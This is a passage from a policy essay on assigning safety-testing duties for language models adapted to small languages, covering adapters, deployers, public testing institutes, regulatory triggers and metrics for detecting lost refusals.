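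A duty to test also need not require a model to pass. The law could let a volunteer group release any model as long as it published the results of a short check, which costs a few hundred dollars, or stated that nobody had run one. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small firms but would keep them fully liable for harm. The risk of a lawsuit may deter unpaid volunteers more than the paperwork does.

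### Why a weak duty on adapters can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how a rule for adapters alone could reduce safety. In their simplest model, the original developer brings a product to safety level b₀, and the adapter then raises it to b₁. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. If each gets half, their profits are

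original developer: ½ r b₁ − c₀ b₀²

adapter: ½ r b₁ − c₁ (b₁ − b₀)²,

where r is the revenue per unit of safety and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each firm.

Suppose r is 4 and both costs are 1. Without regulation, each firm adds one unit of safety, so the product reaches level 2 and each firm earns 3. Then suppose a law requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6. The original developer can stop investing in safety, because the adapter must reach 1.6 alone if necessary and still makes a small profit doing so. The original developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.2, while the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

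If the law instead requires a safety level of 1.2 from the original developer and 2.4 from the finished product, safety rises to 2.4 and both firms earn 3.36. Each can invest more because it knows the other must do the same.

In the economic model, customers pay for safety and the two firms share the proceeds. That could describe a bank's chatbot built on a licensed model, but not a free Khmer model, from which Meta earns nothing directly. Meta has little financial reason to improve safety in Khmer whether or not adapters have duties, so the backfiring effect is a weaker argument against imposing duties on community projects.

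### The deployer

Someone who runs a chatbot for the public knows who uses it and what they ask, and often earns money from it. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* contrasts rules on development, which might require a non-profit to get a licence or an audit before publishing a model, with rules on deployment, which would hold liable only a person who used the model illegally. The paper favours rules on deployment because it expects rules on development to concentrate power in a few large companies.

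Some faults appear only in the finished service. Hacker and Holweg describe a chatbot that looks up answers in outdated maintenance manuals, and those answers could lead to injuries. Testing the model alone would not find this problem, because the error is in the documents. A clinic's chatbot could fail in the same way if it used an old list of drug doses.

A small clinic using an adapted model may have nobody who can design a safety test, and it often can't find out how the model was trained. Having a hundred clinics repeat the same basic check would also be wasteful. Larger deployers have resisted extra duties. AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms in Europe, asked the European Commission to treat fine-tuning as a normal activity of deployers that doesn't make them providers.

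Deployers can test a model's answers without the training data, and large deployers can refuse to buy models that lack published test results. Such refusals would give commercial adapters a reason to test, but they wouldn't help people who run a model on their own computers, because those people have no separate deployer to protect them.

### A public body

A national or regional institute could maintain test prompts, pay panels of native speakers and lend computing power to small projects. A single Swahili test set would serve every Swahili model. At the rates used earlier, three readers for each of 100 derivatives would cost about $54,000, a tenth of the reported cost of Latam-GPT. Writing the prompts and employing permanent staff would cost more.

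Governments have mostly considered public testing for more powerful models. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the federal government set criteria for which "dual-use foundation models" should be tested before release, and that the results be made public where possible. Small language models would probably fall outside such criteria, so a language institute would need a different mandate.

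The greatest danger is that a state could use the tests to suppress criticism. China's standard already includes political harms. A government may also be unwilling to pay for good tests in the language of a minority it distrusts. To reduce these problems, an institute could report separate scores for ordinary harms, such as fraud and poisoning, and for offences against religion or the state. Users abroad could then ignore the second score. A regional university network could cover languages that a national government neglects.

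Speakers of the language should help choose the prompts as well as mark the answers. CIVICUS's *From Platforms to Commons* describes how community projects such as Masakhane, a research network for African languages, seek a direct role for speakers in shaping the systems that affect them. Stanford HAI's *Mind the Language Gap* also favours involving native speakers throughout development. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the communities involved in African language technology have distinct and often conflicting interests, so an institute would need panels from several groups and a way to publish their disagreements.

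### What should trigger a duty

Williams and colleagues suggest that a good trigger should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. None of the main candidates meets all four criteria.

The compute used to adapt a model is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's safety has changed. In Technology's Legal Edge, lawyers report seeing fine-tuning quickly change what a model could do, even when the dataset wasn't particularly large. A lower compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would cover many harmless projects and still miss a short training run that removed a model's refusals.

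**Number of users.** A model that isn't especially capable can still do a lot of harm if many people use it. *General-purpose AI model reach as criterion for systemic risk*, another study for the European Commission, makes this point about biases. But an adapter can't count the users of copies that people run privately, and a model for a language with 200,000 speakers could never meet a threshold of a million users. A threshold based on the share of a language's speakers who use the model would be fairer to small communities.

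**Use in sensitive services.** This trigger tracks the consequences of a mistake better than compute does, but it can be hard to tell when a sensitive use begins. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a general assistant available to all of a company's staff, some of whom ask it to summarise job applicants' CVs. CERRE proposes lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, similar to EU guidance on medical software. Regulators could list adding a language as a substantial change. This trigger would still miss a general chatbot that isn't sold as a health service but whose users ask about pregnancy or poison.

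The law could require testing by anyone who claims that a model supports a particular language. Someone who advertises a Khmer model, for example, would have to show how it handles harmful requests in Khmer. Regulators can easily check whether a developer has made such a claim, and the claim identifies the language to test. Developers might avoid the duty by not listing any languages, so the law would also have to count a product name or a Khmer user interface as a claim. This rule would cover many volunteers, which is acceptable only if the duty is small.

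Williams and colleagues would consider duties only for people who modify a model that is already regulated. These people would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if they knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe that their changes could create unacceptable risk. This is a sensible way to deal with someone who deliberately makes a powerful model dangerous, but it would miss most language projects, because their base models are too small to be regulated and any loss of refusals is usually accidental. Like Meta's rule on "known dangers", it could also give adapters a reason not to test.

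### Measuring a change in behaviour

A regulator could instead measure how much an adaptation changed the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues studied this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, which published their study in 2025 without endorsing it. They described two ways to decide when a modified model should count as a new one under the EU AI Act.

The first is to test both versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles, which consist of scores for four broad kinds of cognitive ability. If Oᵢ is the original model's score for ability i and Aᵢ the adapted model's, the difference between them is

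d = Σ |Oᵢ − Aᵢ|.

Another option is to compare the models' answers question by question, using the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. A result of 1 means the models always choose the same answers, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

The second approach is to predict the change in capabilities from how the model was adapted, for example from the compute, money or data used. This takes fewer resources, but someone first has to show that the predictions are accurate. For a method such as LoRA, researchers would apply different training settings to several models and measure how the capability profiles changed. If the settings predicted the changes well, a regulator could set a limit based on them.

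The study sets no threshold for either approach. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so policymakers have to choose the threshold.

Their preferred measure has a serious weakness when applied to language adaptation. A model that stopped refusing any requests but kept its abilities would have the same capability profile as before. They acknowledge that a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave this for future work.

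Comparing the two models' individual answers could detect lost refusals if the questions were harmful requests in Khmer and each answer were classed as refusing or complying. Suppose the original refused 90 of 100 requests, and the derivative refused 50 of those 90 and complied with the rest. The models would agree on 60 requests, while chance would predict 50, so κ would be (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Swapping the two models' answers would give the same κ, so a rule based only on κ could not distinguish a large loss of safety from a large improvement. The change in the harmful-compliance rate is a simpler measure and shows whether safety improved or worsened.

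Any trigger based on measured behaviour also has a practical problem, because adapters must test a model to learn whether they have to test it. It would work better as a second step. Everyone covered by another trigger would run a basic check, and only those who found a large loss of safety would have to investigate further. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, but describes the benchmarks as still in development.

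### Three test cases

Three hypothetical adapted models differ in their training and use. A volunteer uses LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of a small language. A government pays to have a 70-billion-parameter model trained on another 300 billion tokens, and its ministries use it for tasks that include assessing benefit claims. A company lightly fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model and offers it as a general chatbot to five million people. Each original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

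| Trigger | Volunteer's model | Ministries' model | Commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third of the original compute | No, under 0.0001% | No, 2% | No |
| Large measured change in behaviour | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested |
| More than a million users | No | No, if only staff count | Yes |
| Use in sensitive services | No | Yes | Probably not |
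| Claim to support a language | Yes | Yes | Yes, if advertised |

A claim that a model supports a particular language is the best trigger for a small basic duty, because it covers all three models, whereas a compute threshold would miss them all. Widely used models and sensitive services should carry heavier duties.

The volunteer would name the starting checkpoint and publish the results of a few hundred prompts from a public test set, or state that the model is untested. If the volunteer couldn't find native speakers to read the answers, a public institute could provide some. A clinic that later adopted the model would have to test its own service.

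The government can make a full safety test a condition of funding. Because the same state would pay for the model and use it, an independent institute or university should run the test and publish the results. Ministries should also test each sensitive use separately, since a model that correctly refuses harmful requests may still assess benefit claims unfairly. Any threshold based on the number of users should include citizens affected by the model's decisions, even if only officials type the questions.

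The company can pay for its own tests and should repeat them after each major update. Hacker and Holweg recommend a similar division of work, in which the original developer tests the base model in general conditions and the customiser tests the adapted model in its intended setting. Keeping a copy of the base model would help them determine whether the developer or the customiser caused a harmful answer.

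Legislators also have to decide how soon to act. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, adding rules for original developers and regulating adapters only if enough harm occurs despite these measures. They note that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce. For small languages, though, a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety, because few people test the models or collect reports of harm. A requirement to publish basic test results would give regulators some of the evidence they need to decide whether stricter rules are justified.
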